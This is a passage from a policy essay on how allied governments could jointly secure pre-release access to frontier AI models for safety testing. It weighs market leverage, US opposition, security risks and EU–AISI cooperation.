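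Allied governments would have more influence over a reluctant developer if they acted together, because they would control access to a larger market. The EU, Britain, Japan and Canada have a combined economy roughly as large as the American one and about eight times Britain's. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule requiring access to a model for 30 days before its release anywhere would cost the developer $150 million in delay. If only Britain imposed the rule and the developer expected to earn $50 million there, it would skip Britain. If all four imposed it and the developer expected to earn $400 million across their markets, it would wait.

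The bloc has much less influence over the American government. AISI lost access in the autumn of 2026 after a White House request, and a company would find it even harder to resist a formal order with criminal penalties. No realistic amount of European revenue would persuade Anthropic's executives to risk prison. If the whole bloc passed an access law, the company would have to either break American law or leave those markets.

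The allies have some influence in Washington. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies chemicals essential to chipmaking. Threatening to withhold these supplies would be reckless, though, because the allies need American chips and models, and their own companies would lose sales.

Allies could offer strict common security rules for their testers and ask in return for a limit on how long the White House may delay access. This exchange looks more promising because Washington will evidently join an international arrangement that protects American technology. In November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology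 (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

Security is also a reason to keep the number of testers small. If each institute had an independent 1% chance of leaking a given model, sharing it with ten institutes would create a nearly 10% risk of a leak. But developers are vulnerable too. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, has warned that AI companies couldn't stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

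#### Losing access or duplicating rules

The argument against a bloc without Washington is that American officials might see it as an attempt to regulate their companies from abroad and respond by keeping new models at home for longer. The June order shows they could do so within hours. Developers might also release later in countries with heavier requirements, as Meta and Apple did in Europe. Defenders in those countries would then wait longer than others for the best tools for finding security flaws.

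This objection is strong against a new joint access law, at least while the White House is hostile to one, but weak against common forms, shared incident definitions and agreed methods, which reduce the work for American companies. The risk of duplicate rules may even be greater if the allies do nothing, because each parliament will then write its own requirements, as California, New York and the EU have already done.

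The allies could also combine their existing powers and expertise. The EU AI Office has legal powers but few evaluators, so the Commission could appoint researchers from AISI, which has the evaluators but lacks the powers, as independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission would first have to decide whether AISI's agreements with developers compromise its independence, and developers might become less open with AISI. Even then, the arrangement would mainly cover models already on sale in Europe, and early access would still depend on the developer and the US government.
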